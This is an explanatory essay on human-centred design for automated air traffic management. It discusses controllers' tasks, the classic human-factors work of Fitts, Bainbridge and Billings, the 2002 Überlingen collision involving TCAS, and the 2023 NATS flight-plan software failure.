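# Human-centred design of highly autonomous air traffic management

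## What controllers do and what human-centred design asks

Air traffic management (ATM) keeps air traffic safe and flowing by controlling aircraft, managing the flow of flights and organising the airspace. Air traffic control (ATC) is the part in which controllers instruct individual aircraft to keep them apart. Since the 1960s computers have taken over much of the clerical side of that work, but people still make the decisions. Planners now want to automate some of those decisions too. SESAR, the European programme that plans and researches future ATM, foresees full automation in some phases of flight by 2045 and promises that the result will still be human-centric. What that promise could mean depends on what controllers do now and on what researchers have learned since the 1950s about people who work alongside automatic systems.

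### One conflict, start to finish

An en-route controller looks after aircraft during cruise and the long climbs and descents before and after it. Each controller or small team has a sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries, and sees its traffic on a radar display. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), NATS, the main British air traffic control company, teaches trainees to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will soon be closer than both limits.

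Suppose two airliners are cruising at the same level at 450 knots, or 7.5 nautical miles a minute. One is flying east and the other north, and both are 60 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will meet there in eight minutes. The controller has to notice this, perhaps with a tool that projects the tracks forward, and then choose a clearance, which is an instruction or permission to an aircraft.

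Moving one of the two aircraft up or down 1,000 feet would resolve the conflict, provided no third aircraft is using that level. Slowing the northbound one would not help much, because it would have to lose a full minute in eight minutes of flight. That means slowing by about 50 knots, which a jet at cruising height can seldom do. The remaining option is to turn the northbound aircraft a little to the left so that it passes behind the other.

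How much of a turn depends on when the controller gives it. For two aircraft at equal speed on tracks that cross at a right angle, each at distance d from the crossing point, the turn θ that produces a closest approach of m is

θ = 2 · arcsin( m / (√2 · d) )

if we ignore the time the aircraft takes to roll into the turn. With 60 miles to run, 5 miles of separation costs about 7 degrees. Two minutes before the crossing it costs about 27 degrees, and one minute before, about 56. A controller would add a margin to all of these. The arithmetic shows why controllers try to act early, and why somebody who takes over the problem late inherits a harder version of it.

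A good clearance does more than maintain the minimum distance between aircraft. NATS instructors teach a method that, according to Carvell and colleagues, tries to ensure that aircraft will stay separated even if the controller gives no further instructions. When a pilot wants to climb through another aircraft's level, the controller either stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft or turns the other aircraft behind before allowing the climb. The aircraft then stay separated if the radio fails or the controller's attention goes elsewhere, which they might not if the controller cleared the full climb and planned to step in if the gap looked tight.

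The pilot then reads the instruction back while the controller listens for mistakes. For the next minute or so, the controller watches whether the aircraft turns. Sometimes it doesn't, because there is a storm in the way or the pilot misheard, for example. Once the two aircraft have passed each other, the controller sends the northbound one back to its route and hands it to the next sector at the level the two sectors have agreed. There may be a dozen other flights on the frequency at the same time.

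### The team, the network and the tools

Two controllers usually share a busy sector. The executive controller talks to the aircraft and resolves conflicts expected in the next few minutes. The planning controller looks further ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors where, and at what level, each flight will cross the boundary. In the example, a planner might have prevented the conflict by asking the previous sector to deliver one of the two aircraft at another level.

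Flow management staff work even further ahead. They compare the flights airlines have filed with the number each sector can take, and hold aircraft on the ground or reroute them when demand is too high. They reduce the traffic in busy sectors but do not separate individual aircraft.

Cutting the airspace into smaller sectors and hiring more controllers helps to handle growing traffic, but only up to a point. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study by an American expert panel, explains that every new boundary brings more handovers and more coordination between neighbouring sectors, until the extra talking cancels the gain. The panel thought that many of the most congested regions had already been divided about as far as was practicable. Much of the pressure to automate comes from this limit.

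The same panel described what computers had already taken over. Controllers once wrote every flight's details on paper strips and updated them by hand. A controller might identify an aircraft on radar by asking its pilot to turn and watching for the blip that changed direction. Computers now collect and store flight data, smooth the radar tracks, label each one with identity and altitude, pass flights between sectors without a spoken exchange, and warn of conflicts. The panel judged these changes largely successful, and noted that they affected information handling and routine chores far more than planning or decisions.

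Nearly thirty years later, the division of work between tools and controllers is much the same. Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work for NATS, write that tools point out potential conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do, and that no system in operation automates the controller's decisions. This is a fair description of en-route separation, but slightly too broad for the airspace around airports, where sequencing tools propose landing orders and times. In the example above, a controller still chooses the clearance.

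### Fitts and the trouble with monitoring

The question of which choices to hand over to machines dates back to the early days of radar control. In 1950 the American Air Navigation Development Board paid ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, to study human factors in future traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), set out four possible systems: a fully automatic one with no operators, an automatic one that people monitor, a semi-automatic one in which people perform certain critical functions, and one that people run with better displays and computers. Today's proposals still fall within this range.

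Psychologists mostly remember the study for another list, which compares people with the machines of the day. Fitts and colleagues thought people were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience and reasoning from particular cases to general rules. They thought machines were better at speed, power, routine work, calculation, short-term storage and doing several things at once. The group added that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later, and the human half of the list is now dated, since software has become rather good at recognising patterns.

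Fitts and colleagues' case against monitoring has held up better, because it rests on a human weakness that better machines do not remove. They called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping a person alert. People who have little to do for long periods grow bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. An alarm can wake them, but they cannot decide well in an emergency without understanding the traffic in the minutes before it. They therefore have to follow everything continuously, in a job that makes it hard to pay attention.

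They concluded that "human tasks should provide activity" because activity keeps people alert, informed and in practice. They also concluded that machines should monitor people, the reverse of engineers' usual arrangement. For example, equipment should make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

The claim about monitoring was less firm than later citations suggest. The group had laboratory studies of attention to support it, but listed it among the hypotheses that still needed testing and admitted that people did monitor electrical substations. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the study, warned in the foreword that readers might well dispute it.

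### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of the problems automation creates for operators. It deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including stepping in when the automatic system fails. Automating the easy parts of the work also makes the hard parts harder.

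One reason is that physical skills fade without use, and knowledge becomes harder to recall when people rarely need it. After years of watching an automatic process, an experienced operator may no longer be skilled at controlling it manually. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more than average skill. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

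Time is another problem. Operators keep a running mental picture of what the process is doing, what they predict it will do, and what they plan to do next. This picture takes time to build, and some manual operators came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who has to act at once must do so with very little information. Controllers rely on the same kind of mental picture, which they call "the picture", and the crossing example lasts only eight minutes. They also can't stop the traffic while they think. Bainbridge's own example of a process that operators must stabilise because they can't shut it down was an aircraft in flight.

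Bainbridge's argument about monitoring goes further than Fitts's. Laboratory work had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. But if a computer makes decisions faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, then even someone who could keep watching would be unable to check in real time that the decisions were right. They could only judge whether the decisions looked acceptable, and if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis they would judge. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

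Later writers use two terms for these effects. A person is *out of the loop* when they have only watched a machine work and are therefore slow to understand the situation and take over. *Deskilling* is the gradual loss of ability, and of the standing that goes with it, when a skilled job shrinks to supervision. A person can fall out of the loop within a shift, while deskilling takes years, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for part of every shift or, failing that, practise regularly in a simulator. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

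Bainbridge's paper is limited evidence, because it is a short argument built on other people's studies, and some of those studies point the other way. In one pair of results she reports, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but they did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Automation that takes work off an overloaded person can help. The National Research Council panel added in 1997 that most of the evidence came from cockpits and, to a lesser extent, factories, and that some of it might not carry over to controllers. The ironies identify a danger, but its size in a given control room has to be measured.

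Controllers have no doubt that it applies. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the international federation of controllers' associations, cites Fitts and Bainbridge against what it calls the left-over strategy. It also describes a political push to move controllers from control into monitoring. The federation has an interest in protecting controllers' jobs, but its description of the push is accurate.

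### Billings: command, and what command requires

Fitts and Bainbridge explained what goes wrong, and Charles Billings, a former NASA flight surgeon, tried to set out what a designer should do instead. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) dealt with airliners, some of which had crashed while their automation was working as designed but in a mode that did not suit the circumstances. Its principles are set out in order, each building on the one before.

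The pilot bears final responsibility for the safety of the flight, so the human operator must be in command. To command, the operator must be actively involved, by either controlling the aircraft or directing the people and machines that do. To be involved, the operator must be continuously informed about the state and progress of the operation. The operator must also be able to monitor the automation, because automation fails, sometimes in ways that nobody predicted. This requires the automation to be predictable, since people recognise a fault by comparing what a system does with what they expect it to do, and they cannot form reliable expectations of a system that behaves erratically. The automation should monitor the operator too, because people also fail. The operator must know what the automation is set to do, and the automation must have information about what the operator intends.

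Intent is probably the most practical item, though it sounds the vaguest. If a computer resolves the crossing conflict by turning the northbound aircraft 7 degrees left, a controller who expected a change of level sees an aircraft leave its route for no apparent reason. The radar picture is the same whether the turn is a solution, a pilot's error or a software fault. Only somebody who knows that the plan is to pass behind the other aircraft and then rejoin the route can tell whether it is going well.

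Billings (1996), in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, extended the guidelines to air traffic management. Dekker applied the chain to controllers in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, published in 2014 in HindSight, a magazine of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. He argued that controllers are responsible for separation, so they must remain in command of the traffic, and that the rest of the chain follows from this. Dekker, once Billings's research assistant, also recalled the moral argument behind it. Planners in the 1990s wanted to let aircraft choose their own routes, and accepted that controllers could then not detect every conflict without a machine. Billings objected that controllers would still take the blame, and that nobody can fairly be responsible for something over which they lack full authority.

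This argument is conditional: *if* the controller stays responsible, the controller must have authority. A planner can satisfy it by giving the controller authority or by taking the responsibility away. Billings wrote that a fully autonomous system is "not human-centered, by definition", because once it exists no person has a critical role in it. Billings therefore needed a separate reason to keep a person in command, which was that aviation is unpredictable, with its weather and unforeseen breakdowns, such as the engine failure that crippled a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. Unlike the computers of 1991, people could cope with failures that no designer had imagined. That is an empirical claim about computers, and it needs checking again as they improve.

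Billings also disagreed with Fitts about whether the operator or the machine should have final authority, though the later literature tends to understate this. Fitts wanted equipment that makes a dangerous clearance impossible, so the machine could overrule the controller. Billings wanted machines to monitor the operator, who would remain in command. Both positions are sensible, but a designer who has to decide what happens when controller and machine disagree cannot fully adopt both.

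### A process and a claim

Principles of this sort describe a finished system, whereas human-centred design, as engineers now use the term, is a process for developing one. The usual reference is ISO 9241-210, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2010 and revised in 2019 for interactive systems of every kind. It sets out four activities. The team studies the system's users, their tasks and their surroundings, specifies what the users need, produces a design, and evaluates it with users against those needs. The team then goes back to whichever earlier step the results call into question. Users take part throughout, and the team combines several kinds of expertise.

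The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a sequel by the same panel, describes human-centred design for control rooms. Users and human factors specialists should help develop the tools, and evaluators should test them in simulations with people at the controls. Managers should then introduce the tools gradually and monitor them closely in service. The panel also started earlier than most design teams do, with the choice of what to automate, and argued that automation should compensate for human weaknesses and make use of human strengths. According to the panel, controllers are poor at noticing rare and unexpected events, tend to see what they expect, and have trouble projecting several flight paths through space and time or holding much in working memory. When they have accurate information that stays in view, they are very good at solving problems, particularly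 new ones, and at negotiating solutions with each other. A job that consists of waiting for a rare failure therefore depends on noticing rare events, which controllers do poorly, and makes no use of their skill at solving problems and negotiating.

To call a system *human-centric* is to claim that people keep a meaningful role in it and that it serves them. A team can follow a human-centred design process faithfully and still produce a system that doesn't meet that description. Suppose a control centre decides that software will resolve all conflicts in its upper airspace, and asks a design team for a workstation at which one person can supervise it. The team does everything properly. It observes and interviews controllers and builds three prototypes. The controllers say that the colours are confusing and the alarm is too shrill, and the team fixes both. In the final trials, which last ninety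 minutes each, the participants detect every simulated failure, report a comfortable workload and rate the display highly.

In service, the supervisor has to intervene perhaps once a month. The rest of the time, the supervisor acknowledges messages and watches the software solve conflicts. When the alarm sounds, the supervisor has minutes to understand a traffic situation that the software created. The trials could hardly have revealed this problem, because the participants knew that a failure was coming and were working controllers whose skills were still fresh. The new system will take away the practice that maintains those skills. More important, the centre had settled the division of work before the team began, so the study of users and tasks took the supervisor's job as given, and the process improved only the workstation.

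The design process remains worthwhile. Without it the alarm would still be shrill, and a team with the authority to reconsider the division of work might have done so. But evidence that designers consulted controllers, even at length, is only evidence about the process, so the controllers' role needs to be tested separately.

### Five questions

The sources above supply one. Each of the systems and plans in the following sections faces the same five questions.

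1. *Is the person informed?* Billings's chain requires it, and it covers the machine's intentions as well as the position of the traffic.
2. *Is the person able to decide?* There must be a real choice, and some basis on which to make it.
3. *Does the person have time?* That means time to rebuild the picture, think and act before the options close.
4. *Does the person stay skilled?* The ordinary working week, or training that truly replaces it, has to keep up the abilities that an emergency will demand.
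5. *Is the person responsible only for what they control?* This is Billings's moral argument, and it applies to whoever takes the blame after an accident.

Of these, deciding is the hardest to judge from a written description. Engineers often place systems on a ten-step scale devised by the American engineer Thomas Sheridan and adapted by the National Research Council panel in 1998. At step 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At step 6, the person has a limited time to veto it, and at step 7, the computer acts and then informs the person. (SESAR and EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, have shorter scales.) The panel advised keeping tasks with uncertain outcomes on the lower steps. For instance, a computer can safely hand a flight to the next sector, but an instruction to an aircraft is riskier because the pilot may be unable to follow it.

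On such a scale, step 5 leaves the decision with the controller, but Bainbridge's impossible task suggests that the controller may not really be making it. A controller who approves two hundred solutions in a shift, with a few seconds for each and no means of telling a good one from a bad one, can do little more than press a button. The answer to the second question therefore often depends on the answers to the first and third, and the formal level of automation is not enough to determine it.

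The fifth differs from the others because no display or training course can answer it. Designers determine what a controller can control, but employers, regulators and courts decide what the controller is held responsible for. They may decide this years later, with the recording and as much time as they need.

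## The Überlingen collision: when a machine's order overrides the controller's

One automatic system already takes precedence over the controller's instructions. When two airliners are about half a minute from colliding, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on board each one tells the crew to climb or descend, and the crew must comply even if the controller has just ordered the opposite. (The International Civil Aviation Organization, or ICAO, the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation rules, calls this kind of equipment ACAS.) The rule was much less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when one crew followed TCAS, another followed the controller, and their aircraft collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board.

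### How TCAS reaches a decision

TCAS needs no ground equipment. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer ground radar. The replies give each aircraft's distance, rough bearing and usually altitude, and the computer compares successive replies to work out how fast the gap is closing. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

The test for danger uses time rather than distance, because five miles is plenty between two aircraft flying side by side and very little between two flying head-on. The basic measure is

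τ = 3600 · r / v

where r is the distance in nautical miles, v the closing speed in knots, and τ the approximate number of seconds until the aircraft are closest. *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), a booklet by the American aviation regulator FAA, gives the thresholds. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, they are 48 seconds for a first alert and 35 for an order. The aircraft must also be close in altitude or about to become so. An adjustment covers slow encounters, in which two aircraft could drift very close together without τ ever becoming short.

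At the first threshold the crew hears "traffic, traffic". This *traffic advisory* prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. At the second they get a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb". To choose it, the computer projects both flight paths forward, simulates a climb and a descent for its own aircraft, and picks whichever gives more vertical separation, with a preference for not crossing the other aircraft's altitude. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate over a data link so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The system is designed on the assumption that the pilot reacts within five seconds and climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. If the gap is still too small, the computer can increase the required rate to 2,500 feet a minute or, under certain conditions, reverse the direction of the manoeuvre.

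With TCAS, the computer decides and the pilot carries out the decision, whereas most control-room tools leave the decision to the person. There is a good case for accepting this. According to the FAA, safety studies put the number of near-collisions with TCAS at less than a tenth of the number without it, even though TCAS itself causes a few. *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reported that about 25,000 units were in use by 2011. But the benefit depends on pilots responding as the system's designers assumed they would.

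### One controller at two workstations

The fullest account of the accident is BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for that part of German airspace. Two controllers were on the night shift, but one went to rest at about 21:15 UTC, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The other was left to do the executive and planning work for the whole airspace, along with some of the supervisor's duties. (Researchers in Braunschweig are now designing a digital partner for a lone controller, which a later section describes.)

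Technicians were changing the sector layout that night and had switched the radar system to a fallback mode. The controller knew that this raised the minimum separation from 5 to 7 nautical miles, but not that it also removed the visual conflict alert, and nothing on the screen showed that the alert was off. A working alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision.

The technicians had also disconnected the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup system was faulty. Then a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen appeared. To handle it, the controller had to roll his chair between his workstation and a second one, which had its own frequency and a different map scale. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen.

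Meanwhile a Boeing 757 cargo flight heading north and a Tupolev 154 heading west, most of whose passengers were children, were both at 36,000 feet on tracks that crossed at a right angle. The conflict was almost identical to the example in the first section. The aircraft were still 64 miles apart when the Tupolev's crew first called Zurich, and the controller could have resolved the conflict by instructing one of them to make a routine descent. BFU calculated that he had until 21:33:49 to do so. In Karlsruhe, where the conflict alert was working, a controller saw the danger at 21:33:24. Staff there tried to telephone Zurich eleven times without getting through.

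The BFU thought that one controller could, in general, have handled these three aircraft safely. That is probably right if the control room is working normally, but this controller had lost the colleague, the alert and the telephone that might have caught a lapse of attention, and he knew about only some of these losses. A system manager and a manager assigned to support him were in the room, but nobody had told him why they were there.

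### The last fifty seconds

The aircraft collided at 21:35:32. BFU's timings give the following sequence.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb", as the pilot begins to descend | Finishes the instruction |
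| 29 | Descending | Descending | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | | |
| 19 | | Crew looks for traffic on the wrong side | Gives the Boeing's position as two o'clock instead of ten o'clock |
| 13 | Crew reports "TCAS descent" | | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | Dealing with the Airbus |

TCAS worked as designed. When it issued the resolution advisory, the aircraft were 7.11 miles apart and closing at about 718 knots, which gives a τ of just under 36 seconds. The Boeing was perhaps 50 feet lower, and that difference determined which aircraft TCAS told to descend.

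A copilot on the Tupolev who had no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS command was "climb". The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot flying briefly eased the descent, but the controller's second call interrupted the discussion, and the crew kept descending.

Either order would probably have worked by itself. When the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original level, so it would have passed safely under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS ordered, the two aircraft would have moved apart. TCAS could not reverse its advisories because its rules required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction,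 and they descended almost together.

The instructor's decision to follow the controller is understandable. The controller's instruction came first, it was urgent, and the controller repeated it. The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but elsewhere it described air traffic control as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Under ICAO's procedures, pilots were to use their "best judgement and full authority". The crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and on a parked aircraft, but never in a simulator.

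The controller could not see either advisory. His radar picture updated every twelve seconds, and at 21:35:12 it showed the Boeing only 100 feet below its assigned level, within normal tolerance. He saw the Tupolev start down, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. The Boeing's captain was flying alone when the advisory came, because the copilot had left his seat, and the frequency was busy with the controller's exchange with the Tupolev. The Boeing's crew could not report their descent until 23 seconds after the advisory, when the Airbus was calling on the other frequency.

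### Who has authority, and when it returns

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories regardless of any contrary instruction from a controller. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with an air traffic control instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory, and they must tell the controller about it as soon as their workload allows. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

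Under a companion rule, once an aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with an advisory, or its pilot reports an advisory, the controller "ceases to be responsible for providing separation" between that aircraft and any others that the manoeuvre directly affects. The controller becomes responsible again when they acknowledge a report that the aircraft has resumed its clearance. If the crew reports that it is still returning to its clearance, the controller can instead issue a different one, and becomes responsible again when the crew acknowledges it.

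This suspension predates Überlingen. The BFU's report quotes nearly the same clause from the ICAO rules then in force, though without the words about a pilot's report. Under that wording, the controller stopped being responsible for separating the two aircraft when the Boeing left its level to follow TCAS, a few seconds before he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. Nobody had told him about the manoeuvre, and for about twenty seconds he was still trying to perform a duty he no longer had. But the ban on interfering with an aircraft's flight path began only when a pilot reported the manoeuvre.

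According to the FAA, Überlingen and a 2001 near-collision in Japan also led to new reversal logic in TCAS version 7.1, whose standard dates from 2008. The new logic can reverse an advisory in more of the cases where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. In both incidents a pilot had manoeuvred against the advisory, so the change is a backup for when a pilot breaks the rule to follow it.

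### Whether the controller should see the advisory

BFU also asked ICAO to develop *downlinking*, which sends advisories to the ground automatically. This would avoid delays like the 23 seconds before the crew's radio report. A crew in an emergency should fly first and talk afterwards, so radio reports tend to be late, and someone else may be using the frequency. Controllers also have other aircraft to protect. FAA had originally expected most advisories to move an aircraft less than 300 feet, but an evaluation of an early version of TCAS found that the displacement was often much greater and disrupted controllers' work.

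A downlink might have helped at Überlingen, but the controller would have had little time to use it. The advisories came at 21:34:56, and the radar picture was due to refresh about four seconds later. If they had appeared then, he would have had three seconds to see them, understand them and hold back his second call. That might have been enough, since the second call ended the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit. By the next refresh, only twenty seconds remained before the collision, and the BFU doubted that he could have devised a reliable instruction by then. A faster data link would have improved the odds, but he would still have had to be looking at the right aircraft.

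The main argument against downlinking TCAS advisories to controllers' screens is that the aircraft may not follow them, so a controller who relies on the display could plan around a climb that never happens. The FAA's booklet reports that, under an earlier version of TCAS, pilots did not follow most of the initial advisories that reversed their climb or descent. Some pilots also responded to "adjust vertical speed" by increasing their vertical speed when they should have reduced it, which is why version 7.1 uses "level off" instead.

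The display would also complicate responsibility. A controller might see "climb" beside an aircraft that is still level and whose pilot has said nothing. Under the present rule the controller is still responsible for separation, but any instruction might contradict the advisory. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, opposed downlinking for years and wanted clear legal responsibilities if regulators imposed it anyway. EUROCONTROL tested the idea in simulators after the accident, and controllers there mostly found the information useful. That is evidence that the display helps them follow an encounter, but simulator tests can't determine who is liable. Some control centres show advisories, though many do not, and ICAO's rules still depend on the aircraft's manoeuvre and the pilot's report.

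The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, leaves this question open. Its designers replaced much of the hand-written logic with tables that a computer calculates in advance, weighing the risk of collision against the disruption from unnecessary alerts across a very large number of encounters. They aimed to reduce needless advisories while providing at least as much protection. Standards bodies approved the airliner version in 2018, but airlines replace this equipment slowly and most still fly with TCAS II. Pilots respond to both systems in the same way. The tables are harder for a person to follow than written rules, though this matters less for an order that nobody has time to check.

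### The five questions

The controller was badly informed about both the TCAS advisories and his own equipment. BFU recommended that workstations show when the conflict alert is unavailable, a modest request and arguably more useful than a downlink of those advisories. With the alert working, he would have had almost two more minutes, and TCAS would probably never have had to act.

*Able to decide.* The best answer here is for people to decide less. The Tupolev's commander had a real choice but nothing to base it on. At night neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height or path by eye, and BFU concluded that a pilot has "no better basis for a decision" than the advisory. The controller's radar picture was up to twelve seconds old, while TCAS recalculated every second and had coordinated the two manoeuvres. Under the current rule, the pilot's one remaining decision is whether obeying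 the advisory would endanger the aircraft, which the pilot is equipped to judge.

Pilots have five seconds to start a manoeuvre, so they can follow an order but have no time to debate it. Controllers need time earlier, while an ordinary clearance can still solve the problem.

Pilots rarely have to follow an advisory, but when they do, they must respond at once and correctly, so they need practice to stay skilled. The Boeing's crew had practised in a simulator and responded correctly. Zurich's controllers had no regular training in the fallback mode.

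*Responsible only for what they control.* The rule meets this test better than most. It satisfies Billings's moral argument because it removes authority and responsibility together, for a short and defined period, and specifies how both are restored. It can therefore be human-centred even though it takes control away from a person. The Zurich controller undid the coordinated manoeuvre without knowing it existed, and the weak point of today's rule is that it prevents a repeat only if the crew ignores the controller.

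In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. BFU published its findings that May. The Swiss government apologised to Russia the same day and accepted that people in Switzerland had made errors, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004). Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In 2006 a German court held Germany liable because the country had handed control of its airspace to a Swiss company without a valid treaty. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Spanish courts later ordered the manufacturers of the TCAS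 equipment to compensate some of the families.

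## The 2023 UK flight-plan failure: people as the fallback

Plans for automation usually include an assurance that people will take over if the system fails. People did so in Britain on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, when the software that processes flight plans for NATS stopped at 08:32. Staff began entering plans by hand, and nobody reported a safety incident as a result, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

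The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, appointed an independent panel to find out why. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) and the final report of NATS's own investigation agree on most of the facts but agree less on what NATS should have done differently.

### How one flight plan stopped the system

For each flight, an airline files a plan that gives the aircraft type, the speed and the route as a series of named waypoints. EUROCONTROL converts the plan to a European format, adds waypoints that the airline left out, and sends the result to each country concerned. At NATS's Swanwick centre, a system called FPRSA-R then extracts the British part of the route and passes it on for display to controllers.

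The plan that stopped FPRSA-R was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it was perfectly valid. It arrived with two versions of the route, the airline's short list of waypoints and EUROCONTROL's longer one. According to NATS, the software went through these steps:

1. In the longer list, it found the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace, called APSOV and SITET.
2. It looked for APSOV in the airline's list and found it.
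3. It looked for SITET in the airline's list, working back from the end. SITET was not there, because EUROCONTROL had added it.
4. It tried the next waypoint after the boundary, ETRAT, which was also missing, and then the one after that, DVL, which stands for Deauville in Normandy.
5. It found DVL in the airline's list. But this DVL was Devils Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles from Deauville.

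The flight now appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. FPRSA-R raised a critical exception, an error it had no other way to handle, and disconnected itself until an engineer could intervene.

More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another, but NATS identified six conditions that had to coincide to cause this failure. The system had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without such a failure. NATS's design guide described logic that would have prevented it, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left that logic out of the code by mistake.

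### Two copies of the same mistake

The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped in the same way. Both systems were out of service within about twenty seconds of the plan's arrival.

They had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software. When one cause disables both a system and its backup, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The chance of losing both is

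P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If a power supply burns out, the backup is very valuable because it is very unlikely to fail too. If the fault depends only on the software and its input, a backup running the same software on the same input is certain to fail as well, so it adds nothing.

NATS uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but not for flight plans. It told the CAA panel that developing and testing a second version was expensive, and neither NATS nor the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any other company that did so for flight plans. A cheaper precaution would have been to keep the plan that had just stopped the main system from reaching the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the system should have been designed to do this.

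A person typing in the plan would have been unlikely to confuse a waypoint in Normandy with one in North Dakota. People make many mistakes, but they seldom make the same ones as the software, which is probably the best argument for a human fallback.

### Whether the system had to stop

The software stopped by design, because a wrong route could mislead both controllers, who use flight data to plan, and the tools that use it to predict conflicts. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The supplier added that the system must not lose messages, because later ones amend earlier ones.

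The panel still thought the system should have set the plan aside and carried on, and new evidence soon supported this view. In June 2024 a NATS engineer tested the same plan on the original 2018 version of the software. That version rejected the route as nonsensical, sent the plan to staff for manual handling and continued processing the others. The supplier had dropped this check in 2021, when it rewrote the software for a change to the airspace managed from Prestwick, NATS's other centre. NATS had never known the check existed, and tests with more than 400,000 flight plans did not reveal that it was missing.

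NATS maintains that the discovery does not change its conclusions. But it had told the panel that the system could not send the plan to a person, because the error stopped the software from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. For its first three years, the system could send such a plan to a person. The concern about widespread faults is reasonable, but the system could handle both widespread faults and a single bad plan by setting aside the first bad plan and any later changes to it, alerting a person, and stopping everything only if more plans fail.

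### Sixty plans an hour

In a typical busy hour, FPRSA-R processed 700 to 800 plans. Staff at Swanwick could enter about 60 by hand. They had seven terminals, but all the incoming data came from a single printer, in a format they had to translate themselves. Prestwick had two more terminals, but staff there were qualified only to make minor changes. NATS had sized the manual system to correct the few plans that FPRSA-R rejected each day, not to replace FPRSA-R.

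The controllers' system also stored flight data for the next four hours. If B is the number of hours in store, D the number of flights an hour and M the number that staff can add by hand, the data runs out after

t = B / (1 − M/D)

NATS's first traffic limit was 360 flights an hour, which it described as about 75% of demand, so demand (D) was around 480 an hour. The figure of 800 plans an hour is higher, presumably because it included changes to earlier plans. With M at 60, typing extends the four hours to about four hours and 34 minutes.

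Even that is too optimistic, because the stored data became outdated as aircraft changed their routes, levels and times. Staff had to give priority to updating flights already in the air, and NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be too many changes to enter by hand. It also had to act well before the data ran out, since many flights take off hours before they reach Britain. It limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00.

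After the repair, FPRSA-R processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes. At 800 plans an hour, that is 3,200 plans, which would take 53 hours to enter by hand.

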